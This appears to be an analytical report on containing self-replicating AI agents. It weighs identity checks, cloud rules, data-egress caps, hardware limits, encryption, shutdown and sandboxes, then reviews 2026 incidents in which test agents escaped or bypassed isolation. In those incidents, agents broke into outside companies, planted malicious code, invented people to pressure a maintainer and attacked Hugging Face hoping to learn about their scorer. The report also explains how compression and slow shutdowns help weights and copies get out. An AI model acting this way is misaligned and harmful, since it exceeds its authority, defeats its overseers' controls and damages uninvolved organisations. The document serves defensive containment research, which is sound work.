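- In its 2026 study of 17 face-swapping tools, the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) found that many were still imperfect but some could already impersonate a person live, well enough to undermine digital KYC.
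- Dutch police said in December 2025 that a suspect had opened 46 bank accounts in other people's names using stolen documents and altered images of faces, according to Keesing Technologies' *Beyond frictionless KYC*.
- American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* put the cost of the necessary tools at under $300 in March 2026.

People are poor at spotting the fakes. Business Standard quotes a manager at the security company Check Point, who said that trained experts correctly identified AI-generated faces 41% of the time and the general public about 30%. (The figures do not show how often the same people mistook real faces for fakes, and banks mostly use software for this job.)

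It is much harder to say how common such fraud is. Keesing Technologies cites the governor of the Bank of Italy, who reported about 250 accounts opened with deepfakes or false identities among 500,000 new ones, or one in 2,000. This figure does not show how often forgers succeed, which depends on how many attempts they made. The success rate would be 5% if they made 5,000 attempts and 50% if they made 500. The figure also leaves out undiscovered false accounts.

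The identity-checking company Sumsub has a similar problem with its data. Sumsub's *AI Fake IDs and the New KYC Risk* (2026) reports that general AI tools such as ChatGPT produced 2% of the fake documents detected in 2025. The better AI-made documents are, the more a count of detected fakes will understate them. If checks caught 90% of ordinary forgeries but only 30% of AI-made ones, for example, the true share would be about 6%.

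Forecasts of growth deserve even more caution. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that AI-made documents accounted for 11.9% of deepfake identity fraud in 2025 and relayed a forecast that they would increase 40-fold in 2026. If other deepfake fraud stayed level, fake documents would outnumber the rest combined by more than five to one. That is possible, but many of the numbers in this field come from companies that sell identity checks and have an interest in alarming figures.

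People chose the victims and ran the fraud in all these cases, so none shows an agent passing a real bank's check alone. But they show that people can now buy a convincing fake face or document. The 2025 failures are therefore weak evidence that a current agent with some money would fail the same simple check, and planners should not rely on those failures without a new test.

### How banks and regulators have responded

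FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, warned banks about deepfakes in late 2024, according to Regula, another seller of identity checks. *Banks issue warning over AI-powered identity fraud risks* (Williams, 2026) describes two papers by a US financial-sector council and the American Bankers Association. One covers attacks and defensive tools, and the other proposes 20 actions for government. The work took 18 months, longer than the time between the UK institute's test and the papers' publication in March 2026. Liability pushes banks to replace weak checks, but a check may be useless for a year or more before they replace it.

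Some of the new defences also depend on AI weakness. Biometric Update's *OCR Studio expands KYC fraud detection for AI-generated identity documents* describes software that looks for traces of image generation that people cannot see. That could work well today, but a later generator might leave different traces or none. The Statesman's *AI, deepfakes and money laundering* recommends liveness tests based on skin texture and blinking, details that a deepfake "cannot yet replicate". These tests are also capability-contingent, because later deepfakes might replicate those details.

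The Statesman also suggests relying less on the check at account opening and more on monitoring customers' behaviour afterwards. This should help, because an agent would have to keep up a false identity for months instead of a few minutes, and the bank can change what it looks for. It also gives the bank more chances to use the robust part of the check. If monitoring has an independent 3% chance of exposing a false account each day, it will expose about 60% of false accounts within 30 days and 94% within 90. A more capable agent could reduce that daily chance, though, so the benefit may not last.

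AI companies have started to use similar checks. In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users of its Claude models for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* (2026). Users who fail can try again, but Anthropic may restrict or ban an account that never passes. These checks matter for an agent that copies only its scaffold and needs an account to reach a model.

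### What a signed credential changes

A government can issue an identity credential as signed data instead of a card that a person inspects. The issuing authority digitally signs the holder's details with a secret key, and a bank uses the matching public key to confirm that the details came from that authority and that nobody has altered them. A realistic image of a passport would not pass this check. An agent without the secret key would have to break the signature scheme, steal the key or find a flaw in the software.

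This moves the main step of the check from the capability-contingent class towards the structurally robust one, because the bank now relies on a rule that software enforces instead of judging an image. The claim must still state the range over which it holds, like any claim about computational security, and it covers only forgery.

A signed credential would also stop synthetic identity fraud, which picture checks handle badly. PYMNTS's *Fraudsters Build Synthetic Identities That Fool Traditional KYC Checks* explains that criminals combine real data, such as a Social Security number, with invented details, and that checks that verify each item separately can miss the combination. If one authority signs all the details together, an applicant cannot mix real ones with invented ones.

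The largest project of this kind is the European Union's digital identity wallet, a phone app. Each member state must offer one by 24 December 2026, and all are developing one, according to the Council of the EU. GDPRLocal's *EU Digital Identity Wallet* reported in August that France, Italy and Austria had live or advanced pilot versions while several other countries were late. The EU's cybersecurity agency, quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* (2026), wrote that no wallet had been certified in early 2026 and that it did not expect a security standard by the end of the year. The wallets may be robust by design, but there is little evidence yet of how well the finished products will hold up.

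The wallet also leaves several routes open.

**Other ways to prove identity.** *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, from Estonia's state information authority (RIA), says that using the wallet is voluntary and that other electronic identification will remain. Estonia's other options include an ID card and a mobile ID, which are also cryptographic credentials. But if a bank elsewhere accepts either a wallet or a selfie with a passport photo, an agent can choose the selfie, and the wallet adds no protection. Banks and telecom companies may not have to accept the wallet until late 2027, according to the unofficial tracker *eIDAS 2.0 · European Digital Identity*.

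**Enrolment.** An issuer has to check who a person is before giving them their first credential. If it does this with a remote face match, the contingent step has only moved to enrolment. The check would probably be stronger, because a government can compare the applicant with its own records, which won't include an invented person. Impersonating a real citizen would still be possible. The identity company Namirial also stresses that first registration must be trustworthy, though it is mostly concerned with whether citizens will use the wallet.

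Signatures don't prevent an agent from using a borrowed identity. A person can open an account with a genuine credential and let an agent use it because they were paid or deceived, or because they want the agent to succeed. Criminals already use such accounts, called mule accounts, to move stolen money. Even if only one person in a thousand would agree, an agent that asked 3,000 people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

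Investigators can question the owner of a borrowed identity, whereas an invented one gives them nobody to find. The bank can also close the account and refuse the owner another. It would also help if providers could see that one person's credential had opened accounts at 50 companies, but privacy groups object to that sort of linking. GDPRLocal reports their complaint that the draft rules already weaken the wallet's protections against tracking. The EU may reasonably decide that privacy matters more here, but the wallet will then be a weaker control on agents than it could have been.

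A credential also cannot show who is operating the account. Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction* cites a Regula survey in which 44% of cryptocurrency firms reported AI-assisted or automated activity during identity verification, compared with 31% of firms in other sectors. Regula notes that an agent may be acting legitimately for a customer. Checks that reject all automation would therefore block honest users too, and they would have to get stricter as agents became harder to distinguish from people.

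### Whether cloud providers must identify their customers

An agent could get computing power without going through a bank if a cloud company rented it machines without checking its identity. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal also included requirements for foreign companies that resell US cloud services.

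The rule was about foreign customers, but *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, by the digital rights organisation CDT, points out that providers would also have needed documents from American customers to confirm that they were American. For foreign customers, providers would have had to keep names, addresses, card numbers, cryptocurrency wallet addresses and the times of each access. CDT objected to the amount of data and argued that an existing privacy law forbade some of the disclosures. The Record's *Know-your-customer executive order facing stiff opposition from cloud industry* reported that the industry also opposed the plan.

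The proposal does not appear to have become a binding rule. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, described it as not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 article from a company that sells such checks, still described the final version as unpublished and said providers would get a year to comply once it appeared. US cloud providers therefore seem to have no general federal duty to identify their customers, but many ask for an email address, phone number and payment card for commercial reasons.

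Commerce has since created a narrower duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, aims to prevent companies from China and other listed countries renting advanced chips abroad. Sellers of those chips must find out what checks an overseas data centre makes on its own customers, including who owns or controls them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't answer, the law presumes the seller knows of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first. The design is sound because a data centre's silence leads to refusal instead of approval.

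However, the rule has large gaps as a way to contain agents. It depends on whether a customer belongs to a company from a listed country, so an agent using an invented French company would pass. It doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States. It also applies only above a threshold, which National Law Review puts at 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Two of those chips have enough memory for the 119-gigabyte model that Palisade's agents copied, so more than 370 copies could run below the threshold. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, and that a bill to extend the bureau's authority has not passed.

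The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues that KYC requirements across the AI industry would discourage useful work and expose private data, and that governments should first try higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity. The risk to privacy is real, and stronger cybersecurity would help against agents as much as against people. But higher penalties could deter only the people who help an agent.

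### Paying without passing a check

A cloud company that asks for a payment card relies partly on the issuing bank to have identified the cardholder. Cryptocurrency payments don't carry this check, because anyone can create a wallet without a bank, and the models the UK institute tested could already make such payments in 2025. Firms that exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money often check identities, but an agent that earned cryptocurrency and spent it directly would not need an exchange.

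Paying in Bitcoin avoids the parts of the check that don't depend on AI weakness as well as those that do. No bank can freeze a Bitcoin wallet or reverse a transfer from it. The agent would still need a seller that accepted Bitcoin and asked few questions, and that seller could switch off the machines if it became suspicious. A planner who relies on KYC to prevent replication therefore assumes that no such seller exists or that every such seller will notice the agent. That assumption would be hard to defend for a small number of copies.

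Identity checks could slow the growth of a large population of copies even if they did not prevent the first few. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour (an illustrative price) and each copy needs two chips. One copy would cost about $2,900 a month, which an agent might earn from modest freelance work and pay to a small seller. Three hundred copies would cost nearly $900,000 a month. The agent would have to move far more money and rent 600 suitable chips, either from a large company with more reason to investigate its customers or from many small sellers, each of which might notice something suspicious.

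Many agents won't need to open an account, because their owners will give them access to one. UK AISI classified more than 1,000 public software interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools, and found that those published between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let the AI carry out transactions itself. An owner who shares an account has already passed the identity check, so how much the agent can spend depends on the permission the owner gave it and on whether the owner or the bank can withdraw that permission in time.

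## Hardware, bandwidth and encryption limits

An AI agent that gets better at forgery can pass an identity check that depends on whether something looks genuine, but greater skill doesn't increase how much data a network cable can carry in a day or how much a chip's memory can hold. Physical limits like these are probably the surest controls on the quantities they restrict. But to replicate, an agent only has to transfer and run a working copy, and the amount of data and memory this takes has been falling.

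### How a cap on outgoing data protects weights

The weights of a large model are a very large file, which a company seldom has reason to send anywhere. A developer can therefore limit how much data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes (GB) a day, an agent would need 100 days to copy out a terabyte (1,000 GB), however skilfully it had broken into the system, and someone might notice in that time.

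*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes this with a simple model. If the weights take up S gigabytes and an attacker can send out B gigabytes a day, the transfer takes T = S/B days. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing each day, the chance that the transfer finishes unnoticed is (1 − p)^T. The table below assumes that the attacker can use the entire 10 GB and that p is 2%, an invented figure.

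| Weights | Size | Days to leave | Chance that nobody notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, uncompressed | 1,000 GB | 100 | 13% |
| Same model at a quarter of the size | 250 GB | 25 | 60% |
| Same model at a sixteenth of the size | 62.5 GB | 6.25 | 88% |
| 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter | 13.5 GB | 1.35 | 97% |

Compressing a model's weights to a half or a quarter of their original size is already common, because smaller weights are cheaper to run. Brown and colleagues went much further with Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model. They compressed it to about a sixteenth of its size, then restored its performance by training it on a billion tokens (short pieces of text), roughly 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%.

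They also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might shrink 160-fold, which would reduce a terabyte to 6.25 GB, less than one day's allowance. The 160-fold figure is projected from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, so it is much weaker evidence than the sixteenfold result.

A daily cap on its own only delays a transfer, which always finishes if p is zero. The cap therefore depends on people or programs detecting the transfer, and a more capable agent would presumably be harder to detect. A cap on the total amount transferred is stronger. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that nobody can steal more than 10 GB from a system that lets only 10 GB out. They also warn that strict caps can hurt legitimate users.

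The conflict with legitimate use is serious for a popular product. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten 500-word pages of text a day, which is about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, a 10 GB cap would serve roughly 330,000 people. A service with 100 million users would send out 3,000 GB of text a day, three times the size of the weights in the example, before counting images or video. If an agent could misuse just 1% of that traffic, it would have 30 GB a day.

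A developer can still tightly cap how much data leaves the storage that holds its main copy of the weights. But the machines that answer customers also hold the weights, and there the developer has to check what the outgoing data contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request, in addition to limiting the volume.

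Compression can also help the defender. Rinberg and colleagues had a model restate its answers briefly and then compressed the result, which shrank the text to about 3% of its original size. At that ratio, the service with 100 million users would need to send 90 GB a day instead of 3,000 GB. Customers would have to accept reworded answers, and their devices would need a small model to decode them.

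### What Anthropic says it has deployed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. One limits how fast data can leave the environments where model weights are kept. Anthropic called this control preliminary and more experimental than the others. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that even an attacker who had already broken into much of its system would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected. The report does not give the rate.

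To set any limit, Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which immediately improved its ability to detect intruders. Later in 2025, *Verifying LLM Inference* cited Anthropic's controls as an example of egress limits (limits on outgoing data) that give strong guarantees, a stronger claim than Anthropic itself made.

The standard covers criminal groups and ordinary employees, but not the attackers most relevant here: states that target the company specifically, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. An AI agent that works on those systems is much like such an insider. Employees who want access to the weights need a physical security key and a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Those rules would also constrain AI agents if Anthropic applied them to its agents, but the standard does not promise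 protection against insiders with that kind of access.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in December 2026 that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but they gave too little detail to show whether either company's limits are now low enough to matter.

### The hardware a copy needs

The memory a model's weights occupy, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

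| Model size | Memory at 16 bits per parameter | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 744 billion parameters (GLM-5.2) | 1,488 GB | 372 GB |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 61 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB |

Even with the extra working memory needed to run it, a 27-billion-parameter model fits on one 80 GB data-centre chip, and at 4 bits per parameter it fits on a 24 GB graphics card that a home user can buy. Palisade's agents copied and ran a model of this size, and Pan and colleagues had some success with 14-billion-parameter models that run on personal computers. Both teams gave their agents favourable conditions, but the models would need the same amount of memory anywhere.

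The sixteenfold compression does not reduce these requirements, because the recipient must expand the compressed file and retrain the model before using it. Retraining takes more memory than running the model, so extreme compression makes the weights easier to move but harder to use. For a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the recipient would need many data-centre chips.

A household device with 8 GB of memory will still have 8 GB in five years, but the smallest model able to replicate could shrink. If its size halved every year (an invented rate), a requirement of 1,488 GB would fall below 80 GB in just over four years and below 8 GB in about seven and a half. Agents would then get past the limit because researchers had learned to fit the same skills into a smaller file, not because the agents were clever. People will also buy devices with more memory in the meantime. The limit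 is still useful, because at any given time the models that fit on a laptop are less capable than those that need a data centre.

### Encryption and the best known attack

Practical ciphers have only computational security, so encryption is not a physical limit. An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try every 128-bit key, but a better method of attack could make that search unnecessary.

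In July 2026, a much better attack appeared against HAWK, a scheme for signing data digitally. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use if engineers manage to build them large enough. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, helped mostly with project management.

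For HAWK-256, a version with small keys, the attack reduced the expected work from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it took about three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. At the same speed, 2^64 operations would take around 28,000 years. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack, but they would have to be twice as long to regain their intended strength, which removes much of the scheme's appeal. *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards* (qtonicquantum) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public, although Anthropic had told them about it in June.

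The same model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The standard version scrambles the data in ten rounds, and the attack works on only seven, so it does not break the full cipher. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still far from practical.

At first the model did not engage with the problem because it considered any improvement impossible. After a researcher told it that models tend to give up on this task and need encouragement, it rewrote its own scaffold to look for new ideas. If Anthropic had stopped after the first runs, it would have wrongly recorded that the model was incapable of the task, which matters for anyone relying on failed tests.

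### The November lattice results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, all based on results from an unreleased Claude model. A lattice is a grid of points, and the grids used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about them seem to be very hard even for quantum computers. Two US standards rely on that difficulty, ML-KEM for agreeing on a secret key and ML-DSA for producing signatures. Both use "structured" lattices, whose regular patterns make the keys smaller but might also give an attacker something to exploit.

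The main paper describes a quantum method whose number of operations grows much more slowly with key size than that of earlier methods, but it may not be faster at the sizes people use. As an invented example, suppose an old method needs 2^(0.3n) operations for a problem of size n, and a new one needs 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 512, the old method needs about 2^154 operations and the new one needs 2^729. At n = 16,384, the new method needs far fewer operations, 2^2,744 compared with about 2^4,915.

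The real standards are on the safe side of the crossing point. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, judged that at the standards' key sizes the new attack would take far more computing power than older attacks that are already impractical. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, panel member Vadim Lyubashevsky said that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall well short. Lyubashevsky works for IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, but Britain's cybersecurity agency and Anthropic reached the same conclusion.

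NIST, the US standards agency, reaffirmed its confidence in the standards on 3 December and said it would retire older algorithms sooner, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. The panel acknowledged that improvements to the attack could change its assessment. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Anthropic said that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones.

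On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies did not identify the systems, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Gongora reports in *Digital security* that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, had advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of older public-key cryptography, was affected.

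### Which class encryption belongs to

Encryption is arguably capability-contingent because AI models are now finding better attacks. In June 2026, the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* disputed a defence of using ML-KEM alone, without a second, elliptic-curve layer of protection. The defence relied partly on there being no known attack that exploited the relevant structure at the standard's key sizes. That was still true after November, but it is the same kind of evidence as a failed test, and one discovery could change it.

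Others would call encryption structurally robust because experts maintain the system that protects people, and no single algorithm is essential to it. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, argues that cryptographers design for the possibility that their algorithms will become obsolete. Researchers publicly attack candidate algorithms, standards bodies keep alternatives based on different mathematics, and well-designed products can switch between them. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls the ability to replace algorithms without interrupting operations "crypto agility". On this view, the HAWK case is a success because reviewers removed the algorithm before anyone depended on it.

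The second answer is right only where a scheme can be replaced faster than it can be attacked. HAWK was easy to abandon because nobody had deployed it. Deployed cryptography can take years to replace, and a model could produce an attack on it in sixty hours of work. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant key exchange, and OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

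Some controls built into hardware can fail because of a mathematical discovery. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency about hardware roots of trust, components built into a device to check that its software is genuine. Their algorithms may be difficult to update during the device's lifetime, so the owner may have to replace the hardware.

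Replacing the encryption also does not protect data that has already been copied. Someone who copies an encrypted file today can keep it until a better attack appears. This may matter less for model weights than for medical records, because an old model loses value as better ones appear. If an attack let someone forge the issuer's signature on identity credentials, replacement would stop the false credentials, but only after every issuer and every bank had switched.

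A single encryption algorithm is therefore best treated as capability-contingent, though often with an enormous margin. A system can count as structurally robust over a stated range if it combines two algorithms based on different mathematics and its owner has shown that either can be replaced within, say, a month. Even then, the two layers may not fail independently. ML-KEM is commonly paired with an elliptic-curve method, and within a week AI research produced discouraging results about one of these layers and, if Prince is right, the other.

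The mathematics of encryption is not yet the weak point for most decisions about containing agents. Mythos Preview had earlier found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and an agent that exploits such an error doesn't need to break the cipher. A server also needs decrypted weights to run a model, so encryption protects weights in storage or in transit, but not on a machine that an attacker already controls.

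### Disconnection and power cut-off

A computer without power cannot run an agent, and a computer with no connection to anything else cannot send out the agent's weights. Both are true however skilled the agent is, so cutting power and disconnecting the computer come closest to a flat failure curve. These controls work only if the disconnection covers every route out, someone can reach the switch and is willing to use it, and the switch does not depend on software that the agent could influence.

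Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside systems, and described its egress limits as a step in that direction. An air gap suits backup copies and some experiments with unreleased models, but not a product that has to send answers to customers. Even in a laboratory, staff have to bring in updates and take out results, and connecting a cable for an hour is quicker than carrying a drive between rooms and having someone inspect it. Each exception may be reasonable, but connecting the system for an hour every working day would expose its weights for about 250 hours a year.

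Data-centre staff commonly turn machines off through a management program that sends commands over a network. If an agent gained control of that program, it might be able to stop those commands from working. The same applies to a remotely operated circuit breaker. A manual breaker with no network connection avoids the problem, provided that it cuts off the backup batteries and generators as well as the mains supply.

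Somebody also has to decide to cut the power. Suppose shutting down a site costs $2 million in lost business, and letting an agent escape would cost $1 billion. Comparing expected losses, as with the spending limit, the operator should cut the power once the chance of an escape exceeds about 0.2%. Few managers would do this when the chance is only one in 500, especially after several false alarms. Being able to shut down one small group of machines would help, because a false alarm would cost much less.

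Delay gives an agent time to move to another machine. In Palisade's demonstration, each successful move took about 50 minutes on average, according to The Decoder. At that speed, an agent could reach seven more machines if a company took six hours to authorise a shutdown.

Cutting the power works best on models whose weights have never left the developer. Once copies of the weights are on machines in several countries, people in each country must find those machines and have the legal authority to turn them off.

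## Isolated test environments and the incidents of 2026

Disconnecting an agent from the network is rarely practical when testers want to find out what it can do, because it needs software to install and other machines to work on. Testers mostly use a sandbox instead, an isolated environment in which the agent can act without affecting anything outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions but restrict what code it can run and what it can reach.

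In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real organisations' systems during security tests. These incidents are the best public evidence on how well sandboxes contain agents, but they are easy to misread because most of them happened in test environments that were not isolated.

### The parts of a sandbox

| Part | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
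| Physical separation | Test servers with no link to other networks | Nobody connecting them |
| Software rules | A firewall that blocks internet traffic | Correct settings, and no flaw the agent can use |
| Assumptions about the agent | It will use the web only to download tools | The agent's skill and inclinations |

Most sandboxes have little physical separation, and the separation they do have may protect only the tester. Anthropic, for example, runs its security tests on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems. This separation did not protect outside companies when the internet connection was open.

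OpenAI's test environments had no direct internet access, but agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a third-party program that OpenAI hosted internally and that was connected to the internet. This isolation therefore held only as long as Artifactory did nothing for the agents except fetch packages. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but it also assumed that agents would not find flaws in Artifactory that people had missed.

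### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat.

The trouble had begun during training, when an agent got onto the internet through Artifactory on 26 May. An internal team saw some of this activity at the time, but the people who later handled the problem did not know how much it mattered. On 4 July heavy agent traffic crashed Artifactory. Security staff closed a known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. By 8 July the tests had resumed and the agents had found a new way onto the internet.

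OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These agents already knew how to produce the flags, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's data. The scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their results.

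Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July, before anyone at OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. An alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July, and staff linked the intrusion to the agents the next day. By then the agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

An agent can avoid identity checks by using somebody else's account. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents used four accounts on other services, with credentials they had found publicly exposed. They used one account to relay their traffic and another to store data.

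### Tests with the internet left on by mistake

The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

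The models used basic, well-known methods. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target, and it reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In every run it came to recognise that the system was real and carried on anyway. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code on a public software registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

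Mythos 5's run also shows how an agent can fail a task without being stopped. The agent needed an email account to publish the code, and the sign-up required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found an email provider that did not require one.

In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible, tried eight times to exit the test, which had no way for it to give up, and then attacked an outside machine.

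Other developers had the same problem with Irregular's tests. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), an OpenAI model exploited a real website, a Meta model changed a website's database, and a Gemini model reached systems at three companies. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure and said the company had fixed the settings within a day.

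### A test with the internet left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents open internet access so that they could download tools and the test would resemble the conditions of a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

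Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

No agent left, or tried to leave, the sandbox that separated the test from AISI's internal systems. No such barrier protected people outside AISI, which relied on the agents to use the internet only for the task. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider it quickly enough.

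### Defeated controls and missing controls

A control is defeated if it was working as designed and the agent got past it. It is missing if somebody failed to switch it on, set it up wrongly or chose not to have it. A simple way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a ten-line program that tries to open a web page would have reached the internet. It presumably would have in the Irregular tests, since the models went through an open connection, but it would have failed in OpenAI's sandbox.

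Only a defeated control is direct evidence that agents have outgrown it. Let m be the chance that a control is missing when a test starts, and g(c) the chance that an agent of capability c defeats it when it is present. If any agent that looks will find an open exit, the overall chance of failure is

f(c) = m + (1 − m) × g(c).

Suppose the chance of a setup error (m) is 2%. If present agents have a 1% chance of escaping a correctly configured environment (g), the total chance of failure (f) is about 3%, and most failures come from setup errors. If g rises to 50% for later agents, f is about 51%, and better checklists will hardly help. The Irregular cases are evidence about m, and the Hugging Face case is evidence about g. If m alone is higher than the tester can tolerate, the control belongs to neither class.

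Setup errors can also affect several companies at once. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Irregular said the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases had a single cause. If the risk of an error were 2%, three developers sharing one supplier could all be affected 2% of the time, compared with about once in 125,000 times if their risks were independent.

An agent's capability still affects how much harm a missing control causes. An open connection is fairly harmless if the agent cannot do much with it, which may be why nobody noticed earlier mistakes. For example, AISI's trust in its agents was probably safe with models that could not have sustained a deception for days, so it worked like a capability-contingent control although nobody had designed it as one.

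The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) puts the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at the same level on its scale for loss of control. This is reasonable because the scale measures how far agents exceeded their authority. But anyone deciding what to repair needs to separate the incidents, because OpenAI had to redesign a barrier, Irregular had to switch one on, and AISI had to decide whether to have one.

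### What ended each incident

| Incident | State of the isolation | What ended the activity |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Defeated | Hugging Face's response, and many runs coming to an end |
| OpenAI's agents in its own research cluster | Defeated | An alert, after which staff began stopping runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Missing | No intervention reported |
| Claude Mythos 5, test by Irregular | Missing | The registry's security system removed the code after about an hour |
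| Anthropic's research model | Missing | The model stopped |
| Agents at AISI | Open by choice | An alert and shutdown; the maintainer had refused the code |

Google's models also stopped when they detected that a website was real, according to Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*. This is encouraging about how the models tend to behave, but a planner can't count it as containment.

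Stopping the agents was fairly easy once someone noticed them, because they were running on machines that the testers controlled. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert. But the agents' unsanctioned activity had started three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring not built to watch the test. At OpenAI, 11 days passed between the agents' return to the internet and the alert that led staff to stop them. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

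OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is probably true of a repeat of the same incident, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying what had happened, and a different incident might be harder to recognise.

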